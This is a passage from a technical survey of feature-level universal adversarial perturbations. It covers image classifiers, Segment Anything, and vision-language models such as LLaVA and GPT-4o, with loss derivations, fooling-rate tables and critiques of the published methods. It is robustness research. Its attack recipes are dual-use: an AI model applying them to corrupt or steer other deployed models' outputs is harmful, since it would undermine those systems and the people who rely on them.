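Most of the losses so far depend on the classifier's output, and several need the correct label of every image. An attacker can instead look for a pattern that changes a hidden layer's activations as much as possible. This needs no labels, works on encoders that have no classes, and uses gradients only up to that layer. It can also save a lot of computation. *VEAttack* notes that white-box attacks on a whole large vision-language model need its full gradients and labels for each task, so the computation grows with the number of tasks. Many such models use the same vision encoder, and attacking only the encoder avoids that extra computation. Early layers also tend to detect similar things in different networks, so a pattern that disrupts them may work on more than one network.

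The drawback is that the loss targets the output only indirectly, so each method relies on a guess about which change at which layer will disrupt the output.

### The singular vectors of a layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, started from the fact that the perturbation is small. Let $f(x)$ be the vector of activations at the chosen layer. Then

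$$f(x+v)\approx f(x)+J(x)\,v,$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel. The pattern therefore changes the layer's output by about $J(x)v$. To disturb the layer on many images at once, they maximise the total size of this change:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert_p=\varepsilon}\ \sum_{j}\lVert J(x_j)\,v\rVert_q^q .$$

Stacking the Jacobians of all the images vertically gives a single matrix $J$, and the sum becomes $\lVert Jv\rVert_q^q$. The solution is called a $(p,q)$-singular vector of $J$. When $p=q=2$, it is the ordinary leading singular vector, the direction that $J$ stretches most.

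A case with two pixels, two images and a layer with one unit can be solved by hand. Suppose the Jacobians are $J(x_1)=(3,0)$ and $J(x_2)=(4,5)$. Then

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^{\top}J=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $J^{\top}J$ are 45 and 5, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The best pattern of Euclidean length 1 is therefore about $(0.71,0.71)$. It moves the unit by 2.12 on image 1 and by 6.36 on image 2. A pattern made for image 1 alone would move the unit by 3, and one made for image 2 alone by 6.40. The shared pattern loses nearly a third of the effect on image 1 and almost none on image 2, because squaring gives more weight to the image whose activations are more sensitive.

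For large matrices, Khrulkov and Oseledets use the power method, which multiplies a starting vector by $J^{\top}J$ again and again and rescales it each time. From $(1,0)$, the first step gives $(25,20)$, or $(0.78,0.62)$ after rescaling, and the second gives $(0.72,0.70)$. With a limit on each pixel, the step becomes

$$v\leftarrow\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J^{\top}\psi_q(Jv)\big),\qquad \psi_q(u)=\mathrm{sign}(u)\,|u|^{q-1},$$

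where $\psi_q$ acts on each entry separately. In the example, with $q=2$ and a budget of 10, the first step already reaches the answer, $(10,10)$.

$J^{\top}J$ stays the same when a gradient changes sign, as does the second-moment matrix used against channel decoders in the previous section. Opposite gradients from different images therefore don't cancel out, but $v$ and $-v$ get the same score, so a tester should try both.

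The stacked matrix for 64 images at the first pooling layer of VGG-19 would need about 30 terabytes of storage. The power method needs only the products $J^{\top}u$ and $Jv$, which standard deep-learning software can compute without storing the matrix. The first product is the gradient of $u\cdot f(x)$ with respect to $x$, and the second is the gradient of $v\cdot(J^{\top}u)$ with respect to $u$.

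With 64 images, $q=10$ and a budget of 10 out of 255, the best patterns fooled VGG-16 on 52% of new images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. On VGG-19, 16 images were enough to reach 56%, and a $q$ of 5 raised the rate to about 63%. The original iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached only about 20% with 128 images in the same setting. These rates are low by current standards, but they showed that a feature objective needs little data.

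The singular value did not reliably predict how well a pattern fooled the network. Among the four VGG-19 layers Khrulkov and Oseledets reported, the one with the smallest singular value (785) gave the highest fooling rate, 60%, while the one with the largest (3,064) gave 52%. Layers near the input generally worked better. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that the patterns for these layers looked like edges, and suggested that the patterns disrupt recognition by adding false edges to the image. The linear approximation is probably also more accurate for these layers, because fewer nonlinear steps separate them from the pixels.

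### Maximising activations without images

At about the same time, Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, did without images altogether. Their method feeds the pattern alone into the network and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FFF}}=-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar l_i(v),$$

where $\bar l_i(v)$ is the mean activation of convolutional layer $i$ after the ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. The idea is that spurious activations at one layer mislead the next, and that the errors build up until the network gets the label wrong. With a product, doubling the activations of any layer lowers the loss by the same amount. A sum would let the optimiser concentrate on whichever layer has the largest numbers.

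Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, improved this method and called the result GD-UAP. It replaces the mean activation with the Euclidean norm and can add the pattern to stand-in images $d$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}=-\sum_{d}\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\lVert l_i(d+v)\rVert_2 .$$

Stand-ins for real images matter because the pattern's own values lie between −10 and 10, while real pixels range from 0 to 255. A pattern that strongly activates the network on its own may have little effect when added to a photograph with much larger values. GD-UAP's "range prior" is Gaussian noise with the same mean as the training images and 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. On VGG-16, the fooling ratio was 45.5% without stand-ins, 63.1% with the range prior and 77.8% with real training images. On ResNet-152, the figures were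 29.8%, 37.3% and 66.7%. Random noise of the same size changed about 9% of labels on each network.

GD-UAP's loss doesn't depend on classes, so the method also works on other tasks without modification. For example, FCN-Alex is a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image. A pattern made with the range prior reduced the mean overlap between its predicted regions and the correct ones from 46.2% to 10.4%.

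The loss has no natural stopping point, so the optimiser soon drives many pixels to their limits of +10 and −10. If the gradient still pushes a pixel upwards when it is already at +10, clipping undoes every further step, and the pattern stops changing. The pixels have then saturated, but the activations can still grow, so it is inaccurate to describe this as saturated activations, as people sometimes do.

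GD-UAP tracks the share of pixels at their limit and halves the whole pattern when that share grows by less than 0.00001 in a step. Halving keeps the pattern's shape and gives each pixel room to move. In a purely linear layer, the pixels would return to where they were, but in a deep network the gradient at the halved pattern is different, so some of them settle elsewhere. An earlier version halved the pattern every 300 steps, which did harm late in a run because the pixels hadn't always reached their limits again.

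The summary in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* misstates this rule as halving after every iteration. With GD-UAP's learning rate of 0.1, a reimplementation based on that summary would hold each pixel to roughly 0.1 and wipe out the pattern. A saturated pattern can still be a good one, since the best pattern against a linear classifier has every pixel at its limit. Saturation is a problem only if the pattern stops changing while better ones are still within reach, so patterns have to be compared by their fooling ratio. GD-UAP measures this ratio during the run on 1,000 unrelated photographs and keeps the best pattern. "Data-free" therefore means that a method doesn't use the model's training images, but most such methods still use some images.

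Liu, Feng and colleagues changed the loss in their 2023 method, truncated ratio maximisation (TRM-UAP). According to *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025), TRM-UAP raises the ratio of positive to negative activations in the shallow convolutional layers. Its two truncation rates, one for positive and one for negative activations, have to be tuned for each network. It trains on noise or artificial jigsaw patterns instead of real images, following a curriculum that makes the inputs harder over time. TRM-UAP fooled VGG-16 on 94.3% of images and ResNet-152 on 67.5%, far above the original GD-UAP figures. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) optimises a universal pattern on similar stand-in images to keep image generators from editing people's pictures.

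### Gathering features at the last hidden layer

The Feature-Gathering UAP (FG-UAP) of Ye and colleagues attacks the other end of the network. Let $h(x)$ be the features just before the final linear layer. The method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FG}}=\cos\big(h(x),\,h(x+v)\big),$$

averaged over a batch of images.

For small patterns, this is close to the singular-vector objective. If $P$ removes the part of a vector that lies along $h(x)$, then

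$$1-\cos\big(h(x),h(x+v)\big)\approx\frac{\lVert P\,J(x)\,v\rVert_2^2}{2\,\lVert h(x)\rVert_2^2}.$$

Unlike the singular-vector objective, the cosine version gives less weight to images with long feature vectors. Its gradient is exactly zero at $v=0$, where the cosine is at its maximum of 1. The published pseudocode starts from $v=0$, so only rounding errors, which Adam can magnify, would move $v$ away from zero. Starting from a little random noise is safer.

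Ye and colleagues chose this layer because of neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the last-layer features of all the images in a class shrink towards a single point, their mean. Write $h_{i,c}$ for the features of image $i$ in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ for the mean of that class. Collapse means that the within-class covariance vanishes:

$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^{\top}\to 0 .$$

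Ye and colleagues argue that if a class's images lie almost at a single point in feature space, a pattern that pushes one of them over a decision boundary should do the same to most of the others. Consistent with this, cutting the optimisation set from 50 images per class to one per class (1,000 in total) lowered the fooling ratio by less than one percentage point on each of six networks.

Neural collapse does not fully explain UAPs. It draws together the features of images within a class, but a universal perturbation has to work across a thousand classes. Two images with the same features can also have different Jacobians, so the same change to their pixels can shift their features differently.

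With a budget of 10 out of 255, the attack fooled VGG-16 on 98.5% of images, ResNet-152 on 95.6% and GoogLeNet on 91.5%. The larger optimisation set has 50,000 images, as many as the ImageNet validation set used for testing, and the two may be the same images. Any overlap can't account for much of the result, because the patterns optimised on 1,000 images did nearly as well, and those images could make up at most 2% of the test set.

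Ye and colleagues also tested three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention instead of convolutions. On the largest, DeiT-B, FG-UAP reached 85.6%, compared with 69.3% for an otherwise similar cosine loss on the logits. The gap was under three points on the two smaller models. The last hidden layer is therefore at least as good a target as the logits, and sometimes much better.

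The altered images end up close together. On VGG-16, 93.3% of them received the dominant label, "brain coral", compared with only 35.2% for the dominant label on AlexNet. On all nine networks in this test, the dominant label was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. The within-class spread of the features, relative to the spread between classes, also shrank after the perturbation. But Ye and colleagues grouped the altered images by predicted label, so these weren't the same groups as before.

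For targeted attacks, they include the target class's logit in the loss. The published formula adds the logit, but the method minimises the loss, so this would drive images away from the target. An implementation should subtract the logit instead. On VGG-16, the targeted fooling ratio was 93.7% for brain coral and between 72.7% and 83.7% for ten randomly chosen classes. The earlier method of Zhang, Benz and colleagues achieved between 24.3% and 82.3% on the same ten classes.

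### Working from the weights

A Jacobian depends on the image, but the weights of a layer don't. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, use this to find sensitive directions without any images. Their method, IntriUAP, treats a network as an alternation of linear layers $W_k$ and nonlinear layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. ReLU and max-pooling are the usual examples of the second kind. In a simple chain of such layers, a change to the input can grow by a factor of at most

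$$\prod_k \lVert W_k\rVert_{\text{op}},$$

where $\lVert W_k\rVert_{\text{op}}$ is the largest singular value of $W_k$. All the growth comes from the linear layers.

Convolutions are linear, and so is batch normalisation once training is over, since it then multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a constant. IntriUAP writes each of these layers as a matrix and computes its leading right singular vector $r_k$, the input direction that it amplifies most. If $\delta_k(v)$ is the error that reaches layer $k$ when the pattern is present, the method solves

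$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_k\big|\langle\delta_k(v),\,r_k\rangle\big| .$$

If the matrix $J$ in the worked example were a layer's weights, $r_k$ would be $(0.71,0.71)$. Each term is the length of the error times the absolute cosine of the angle between the error and $r_k$, so the loss rewards large errors as well as aligned ones.

The theory gives only an upper limit, which a network reaches only if the error leaving each layer happens to point in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. The results also vary by network. IntriUAP fooled AlexNet on 94.0% of images, VGG-16 on 93.4% and VGG-19 on 92.3%, but ResNet-152 on only 65.5% and GoogLeNet on 60.4%. AlexNet and the two VGG networks are simple chains of layers. ResNet adds the input of each block to its output and GoogLeNet runs several branches in parallel, so the formula for a chain doesn't apply directly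 to either.

The result depends on the input as well as the weights. The method needs some input to compute the errors, and Yan and Tian tried three artificial kinds. On VGG-16, GD-UAP's range prior gave 93.4%, Gaussian noise 86.0% and uniform noise 80.4%. The input probably matters because it determines which ReLUs are active.

An attacker can apply the loss to the first few layers and ignore the rest, which makes IntriUAP useful when only part of a model is public. The fooling ratios with different shares of the weights were:

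| Network | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.4% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.7% | 56.2% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| VGG-16 | 58.0% | 67.1% | 91.5% | 93.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 78.6% | 91.3% | 92.3% |

The 4% loss that the paper's abstract reports for an attacker with half of the layers holds for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but the loss is 26 percentage points on VGG-16 and 14 on VGG-19. Withholding the second half of a VGG network gives some protection, though the attack still changed two-thirds of VGG-16's labels.

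### Pseudo-images cut from the pattern

Noise has the right range of pixel values but contains no objects or textures. Lee and colleagues found a source of both in the pattern itself. When they gave a half-finished UAP to DenseNet-121, the network labelled the whole pattern "safe" and labelled cropped regions of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method, PSP-UAP, uses such crops as training images. Each iteration works as follows:

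1. Draw random noise $z$ and add the current pattern $v$ to it.
2. Cut ten random regions out of the sum and enlarge each to full size. These are the pseudo-images $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$.
3. Add $v$ to each pseudo-image, and rotate it by a few degrees, rescale it or shuffle its four quarters.
4. Update $v$ to increase the norms of the activations, as in GD-UAP, with more weight on the pseudo-images that $v$ affects least.
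5. Clip the pattern to the budget, and rescale it if its pixels have saturated.

The weight in step 4 is the reciprocal of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the pattern has shifted the network's predicted probabilities. The published loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSP}}=-\mathbb{E}\sum_{n}\sum_{i}\log\big(w_n\,\lVert A_i(T(x_n+v))\rVert_2\big),$$

where $A_i$ is the activation at layer $i$, $T$ the random transformation and $w_n$ the weight. Taken literally, this formula doesn't weight anything. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a fixed $w_n$ adds a constant and has no effect on the gradient. The weight has to stand in front of the logarithm to do its job. The pseudocode also moves $v$ up the gradient of this loss, which would reduce the activations. Lee and colleagues report gains from the weighting, so their actual code presumably differs from the formula, and a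 tester should start from the code.

An experiment on ResNet-152 supports the idea behind the method. Randomly transforming the pseudo-images raised the average fooling ratio, while applying the same transformations to plain noise lowered it. Rotating or rescaling an input seems to help only if the input already has some structure.

PSP-UAP averaged 90.0% over AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, compared with 86.4% for TRM-UAP. Most of the difference comes from ResNet-152, where PSP-UAP reached 85.7% and TRM-UAP 67.5%. On GoogLeNet it was slightly worse than TRM-UAP, at 81.4% against 85.3%. PSP-UAP isn't entirely data-free, since Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet training images to tune the transformations and the number of pseudo-images.

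PSP-UAP fails on at least one vision transformer. A pattern made on DeiT3 itself changed only 9.5% of that model's labels, about what random noise does to older convolutional networks, and TRM-UAP changed 6.7%. FG-UAP's results on the related DeiT models, with real images and a different loss, suggest that the activation objective is at fault and that DeiT3 may not be especially robust, though someone who tested it only with PSP-UAP could easily conclude that it is.

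### Attention layers in vision-language models

A large vision-language model uses an encoder to turn the image into vectors, which a language model processes along with the user's text. Attacks on these models usually change the encoder's final output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for a weaker point inside the encoder. They called their method Doubly-UAP, then renamed it VEV-UAP.

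The encoder is a transformer. In each attention layer, every image patch $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $u_i$, all of them vectors. The layer's output for patch $i$ is

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,u_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much patch $i$ takes from patch $j$, and the values are the content that it takes. Kim and colleagues made a separate universal pattern for each of these components, in early, middle, late or all layers. Each pattern maximised the average cosine distance between the component's clean and altered vectors, without using the language model or any text.

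They counted an attack as successful if the model's answers to the clean and altered images were sufficiently dissimilar. For patterns that attacked the values, the success rates on image classification were:

| Layers attacked | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65.5% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| Middle | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Late | 36.2% | 66.4% | 91.6% |
| All | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |

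Values in the middle layers were the best target on all three models. Middle-layer queries did almost as well on InstructBLIP, at 92.3%, and the choice of layer made little difference on Qwen2.5-VL.

On all three models, attacking all layers at once worked worst. Kim and colleagues explain that some components resist perturbation, so including them dilutes the attack. The problem has more to do with the objective than with the model, because the optimiser could have chosen the pattern that works so well on the middle layers, but averaging over all layers led it to a different one. A high score on a feature loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will damage the model's answers.

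Kim and colleagues also compared Doubly-UAP with a universal attack on the encoder's final embedding. On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 80.0% on clean images, 72.1% under the final-embedding attack and 0.3% under Doubly-UAP. In some cases the model just repeated a meaningless phrase. InstructBLIP's score fell less, from 75.6% to 46.8%. The pattern made for LLaVA-1.5 also reduced the older LLaVA's score from 56.6% to 2.1%, but the two models share an encoder, so this is only weak evidence of transfer to a different one.

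LAMP, by Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, is a universal attack on models that take several images at once. Its loss includes a constraint on attention that stops the model from combining information across the images.

### Comparing the methods and choosing a layer

The fooling ratios below are for patterns tested on the network used to make them, with a budget of 10/255. Khrulkov and Oseledets didn't test GoogLeNet or ResNet-152. VEV-UAP has no ratios here because its experiments used vision-language models and a budget of 16/255.

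| Method | Data needed | Layer attacked | What the loss changes | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | 64 images | One, usually early | Size of $J(x)v$ | 52% | – | – |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | All convolutional layers | Mean activations | 47.1% | 56.4% | – |
| GD-UAP | Mean and range of pixels | Convolutional layers or ends of blocks | Activation norms | 63.1% | 71.4% | 37.3% |
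| TRM-UAP | Noise or jigsaw patterns | Shallow convolutional layers | Ratio of positive to negative activations | 94.3% | 85.3% | 67.5% |
| FG-UAP | 50,000 images | Last hidden layer | Cosine similarity of features | 98.5% | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| FG-UAP, small set | 32 images | Last hidden layer | Cosine similarity of features | 97.2% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| IntriUAP | Mean and range of pixels | All or the first linear layers | Errors along singular vectors | 93.4% | 60.4% | 65.5% |
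| PSP-UAP | Noise and the pattern itself | All or a tuned share of convolutional layers | Activation norms | 96.3% | 81.4% | 85.7% |
| VEV-UAP | Unlabelled images | Middle attention layers | Cosine similarity of values | – | – | – |

With only 32 photographs, FG-UAP beats every data-free method here on all three networks. Someone testing their own model can nearly always find that many, so data-free methods are rarely the best choice for a white-box test. Data-free methods are more competitive when the victim network differs from the surrogate.

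Small differences between rows mean little. Lee and colleagues list GD-UAP at 90.0% on VGG-16 and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, while the original paper reports 63.1% and 71.4%. The network version or implementation details can evidently shift a result by more than 25 points in either direction. Tables copied from earlier papers can also contain mistakes. For example, Yan and Tian's comparison of limited-data methods lists the singular-vector results for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 under AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16.

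In these studies, the best layers to attack were the early layers for singular vectors, the last hidden layer for FG-UAP and the middle layers for VEV-UAP. The input probably explains part of this difference. Noise activates early filters much as a photograph does, but its deep features are unlike anything the network computes in normal use, so a data-free method gains little from attacking them. With real images, deep features are a better target because they are closer to the decision. In a vision-language model, the encoder's last layer is still far from the answer because a whole language model comes after it.

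The best depth varies between networks, even for a single method. Lee and colleagues tuned the share of convolutional layers included in PSP-UAP's loss for each network, settling on 100% for VGG-16, 65% for ResNet-152 and 20% for Inception-v3. For an unfamiliar model, a practical approach is to do short runs at several depths and compare the resulting patterns by their effect on the final output, because losses aren't comparable between layers, as the singular values for VGG-19 showed.

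## Contrastive objectives that treat the perturbation as an input of its own

Most of the feature losses so far move an image's representation away from its original position. Han, Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Segment Anything Meets Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, instead fed the perturbation itself to the encoder as if it were an image, and optimised it so that its features would stay nearly the same when a photograph was added to it.

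The attack targeted Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). SAM takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the indicated object. One encoder processes the image and another processes the prompt. A small decoder combines their outputs and gives every pixel a value, and pixels with positive values belong to the mask.

SAM's masks have no class labels, so there is no fooling ratio. Han and colleagues instead measured the intersection over union of the masks for the clean and altered images, which is the area the two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A lower value means a stronger attack. If both masks are the same size, a value of 60% means that they share three quarters of their area, and 15% means about a quarter. The tests used 100 unseen images from SA-1B, SAM's training collection, with random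 point prompts and a budget of 10/255.

### The attack on masks and the moving target

Han and colleagues first adapted Attack-SAM, an input-specific method that changes an image until its mask differs from the clean one. On a single image, this reduced the overlap between the two masks to 0%. To make a universal pattern, they used a new training image at every step. On unseen images, the pattern reduced the overlap to 59.5%, compared with 87.0% for random noise.

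Their explanation is that each new image has its own clean mask, so the goal of the optimisation changes at every step. The 0% result is weak evidence for this, because an attack on one image is easier anyway. Gradient averaging on classifiers also uses new images and labels at every step, yet it still reaches fooling ratios above 90%.

A later attack on SAM's masks is also evidence against the explanation. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *DarkSAM*, drew ten random prompts for each image and merged the resulting masks into one. They then pushed the values of object pixels towards −1 and those of background pixels towards +1, with an extra loss term that distorts fine texture. The two values are fixed, but the regions they apply to differ, so the target still changes from image to image. On SA-1B, with point prompts and a budget of 10/255, the attack reduced the overlap with the annotated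 masks from 77.2% to 0.14%. Their universal version of Attack-SAM lowered it by only 9.5 points. A changing target therefore doesn't prevent a universal attack on masks, although Attack-SAM evidently adapts badly to the universal setting.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, made patterns that cause commercial vision-language models to describe any image as if it were a chosen target picture. Their baseline compares each altered image with one random crop of the target picture per step, so the target keeps changing. Using several crops per step raised the success rate on unseen images from 38.0% to 46.7% for GPT-4o. Averaging over $m$ independent crops reduces the gradient variance caused by the choice of crop by a factor of $m$. The gain is modest, and much smaller than the difference between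 59.5% and what Han and colleagues achieved next.

### The perturbation as anchor

The remedy uses InfoNCE, the contrastive loss from the first section, with an unusual choice of samples. The anchor is the pattern $v$ alone. The positive is the pattern plus a random natural image $x$, and the negatives are other natural images $x_1,\dots,x_K$. If $E$ is the image encoder's output scaled to length 1, the loss is

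$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(E(v)\cdot E(v+x)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(E(v)\cdot E(v+x)/\tau\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp\big(E(v)\cdot E(x_i)/\tau\big)} .$$

The vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The method works as follows:

1. Run the encoder once on a set of natural images and store their features. The encoder's weights never change, so these features stay valid for the whole run. In ordinary contrastive training they would go out of date.
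2. Encode the pattern alone, then the pattern plus a random image.
3. Compute the loss against the stored negatives, and update the pattern to lower it while keeping it within the budget.

Here the optimiser lowers the contrastive loss, as in training, instead of raising it.

With 100 negatives and a temperature of 0.1, the overlap on unseen images fell to 15.0%. The loss involves no prompts or masks, so the same pattern should work with any prompt. In the examples Han and colleagues show, it shrank the masks from point prompts towards the point, and it enlarged the masks from box prompts and blurred their edges. They suggest that the pattern makes the decoder's output similar inside and outside the object, but they have no firm explanation. They give overlap scores only for point prompts.

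### What to add to the pattern

Han and colleagues tried several ways of altering the pattern to make the positive:

| How the positive differs from the pattern | Overlap with the clean mask |
|---|---|
| Cropped and resized | 85.1% |
| With a square cut out | 75.5% |
| With uniform noise added | 81.1% |
| With a colour shift | 61.6% |
| With a natural image added | 15.0% |

Cropping the pattern worked hardly better than using random noise as the attack. Han and colleagues point out that nobody crops the pattern when using it, and that natural images are smooth, like a colour shift and unlike noise. A simpler explanation for the whole table is that only the last row optimises the pattern as the encoder receives it in an attack, added to a photograph. Multiplying the photograph by 1.2 before adding it gave a slightly lower overlap, 14.2%, and the method worked over a fairly wide range of weights.

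### The loss in numbers

For the finished pattern, the mean similarity was 0.87 for positive pairs and 0.34 for negative pairs. With $\tau=0.1$ and 100 negatives, these means give

$$\mathcal{L}\approx-\log\frac{e^{8.7}}{e^{8.7}+100\,e^{3.4}}=-\log\frac{6003}{6003+2996}\approx0.40 .$$

If the positive and all the negatives were equally similar to the anchor, each of the 101 candidates would have a softmax probability of $1/101$, and the loss would be $\log 101\approx4.6$.

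Using the means is a simplification. The exponential gives the most similar negatives extra weight, so any spread in the similarities raises the loss, and the true average loss is at least 0.40. For example, if half the negatives had a similarity of 0.24 and half had 0.44, the mean would still be 0.34 but the loss would be 0.57.

### Number of negatives and temperature

More negatives made the attack stronger, with diminishing returns:

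| Negatives | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 38.9% | 30.7% | 24.8% | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 changed little, with an overlap of 13.5% at 1. Lowering it below 0.1 did harm, increasing the overlap to 22.8%, 60.6% and 64.6% at three successively lower temperatures.

Han and colleagues credit the variety of the negatives. A low temperature concentrates the loss on the few negatives most similar to the anchor, which they compare to having fewer negatives. The formula suggests another explanation, which is that the loss flattens out too early. If every negative has the same similarity $s_-$ and the positive has $s_+$, the loss simplifies to

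$$\mathcal{L}=\log\big(1+K\,e^{-(s_+-s_-)/\tau}\big).$$

The loss levels off once the gap $s_+-s_-$ is well above $\tau\log K$. With 100 negatives and a temperature of 0.1, this threshold is 0.46, and the finished pattern's gap is 0.53. At a temperature of 0.01, the threshold would be only 0.046, so the loss would level off after a small improvement. At a temperature of 1, it would be 4.6, more than the largest possible gap of 2, so the loss would never level off.

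With one negative the threshold is zero. At a gap of 0.53 and a temperature of 0.1, the gradient would then be about 67 times weaker than with 100 negatives, though Adam would partly compensate. A quick test using 100 copies of a single stored image as the negatives could separate the two explanations. The overlap should stay near 38.9% if variety matters and fall towards 15% if early flattening is the cause.

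### Reading the similarities

Han and colleagues also compared the encoder's features for four kinds of pairs:

| Pair | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Pattern alone, and pattern plus a natural image | 0.87 |
| Pattern alone, and a random natural image | 0.34 |
| A natural image with and without the pattern | 0.40 |
| Two random natural images | 0.55 |

After the attack, an image is less similar to its original than two unrelated images are to each other. The measured similarity is 0.40, and it would be 0.34 if the altered image had exactly the features of the pattern, so little of the original remains in the features. The pattern dominates them even though its pixel values are far smaller than the image's.

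Han and colleagues conclude that the positives give the pattern its own features, which survive when an image is added. This agrees with the earlier view that universal perturbations are themselves features. The figure of 0.87 supports the claim that the pattern has such features, but doesn't show that the positives produce them. FG-UAP has no term for positives, yet its dominant labels also matched the labels of the perturbations alone, so patterns made with an ordinary feature loss may dominate in the same way.

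They interpret the role of the negatives differently. Two random images have a similarity of 0.55, so the encoder's features must include something common to all images. Using many images as negatives pushes the pattern away from them, which would lead it to cancel this common part.

A rough calculation shows how much cancelling is consistent with these similarities. If each image's features consist of a common part and a remainder that is unrelated from image to image, a similarity of 0.55 means that the common part has length $\sqrt{0.55}\approx0.74$. The pattern's similarity of 0.34 to random images then means that it has a component of $0.34/0.74\approx0.46$ in the same direction. This component is smaller than an image's but still points the same way. It may have been small to begin with, because a faint pattern on its own doesn't look much like a photograph. Han and colleagues don't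 report the similarity for a pattern made without negatives, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.34 can't be attributed to the negatives.

The negatives also rule out a useless solution. A pattern whose features lay exactly along the common part would have a similarity of 0.74 with every image, even if adding it to an image changed nothing. The positive term alone would reward this pattern, but a loss with negatives does not, because the pattern is just as similar to them.

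### The missing control

The successful attack differs from the failed one in several ways at once. It acts on the encoder's features instead of the mask, uses the pattern as the anchor, and adds negatives. To separate these, one would make four patterns with the same images, budget and number of steps:

- one that lowers the similarity between $E(x)$ and $E(x+v)$, with no contrastive term
- one that only raises the similarity between $E(v)$ and $E(v+x)$
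- one that only lowers the similarity between $E(v)$ and the stored images
- one that uses the full loss.

The second pattern needs a plain cosine loss, because InfoNCE without negatives is always zero. If the first pattern also brought the overlap down to about 15%, the gain would come from attacking the encoder. If the second pattern's similarity to random images were much higher than 0.34, that would support the idea that negatives cancel common features.

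The closest existing experiment is by Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*. They made a universal pattern for SAM by maximising the squared Euclidean distance between the encoder's outputs for clean and altered images, with no contrastive loss. They used 100 training images in batches of ten, and scaled each image's gradient to the same length so that no image dominated. On 100 other images from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, the overlap with the annotated masks was:

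| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal pattern | 59.9% | 59.0% | 45.1% | 20.1% | 11.2% |
| Input-specific perturbation | 59.9% | 16.7% | 11.6% | 9.4% | 7.3% |

At 8/255, the universal pattern reduced SAM's score to about a fifth of its clean value. This can't be compared directly with the 15.0% that Han and colleagues reported, because they used different images and took SAM's own clean masks as the reference. Still, a plain feature distance came close to the contrastive result with a smaller perturbation budget and only 100 steps, even though each image had its own clean features to move away from. This suggests that most of the improvement came from attacking the encoder and less from the contrastive loss.

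### Changes for video in SAM 2

SAM 2 segments video. The user marks an object with a prompt on the first frame, and the model follows it through the rest using the stored prompt and a memory of features from recent frames. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that DarkSAM lowered SAM's score on two video collections by 98% but SAM 2's by 22%. Altering a single frame did little, because the memory still held clean features from neighbouring frames. Their method, UAP-SAM2, adds one pattern to every frame. It divides each training frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each, so that the pattern doesn't depend on a particular prompt.

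The objective has three terms. The first pushes the mask values of object pixels towards those of background. The second is contrastive, but its anchor is the altered frame instead of the pattern. Let $e_i$ be the average of the features of several randomly altered copies of the clean frame $x_i$. Written as a loss to minimise, the term for this frame is

$$\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E(x_i+v),\,e_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\cos(E(x_i+v),\,E(x_k))/\tau\big)} .$$

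The frame's own clean features are the negative, and frames $x_k$ from other videos are the positives. The third term lowers the similarity between the features of consecutive altered frames, to disrupt the memory.

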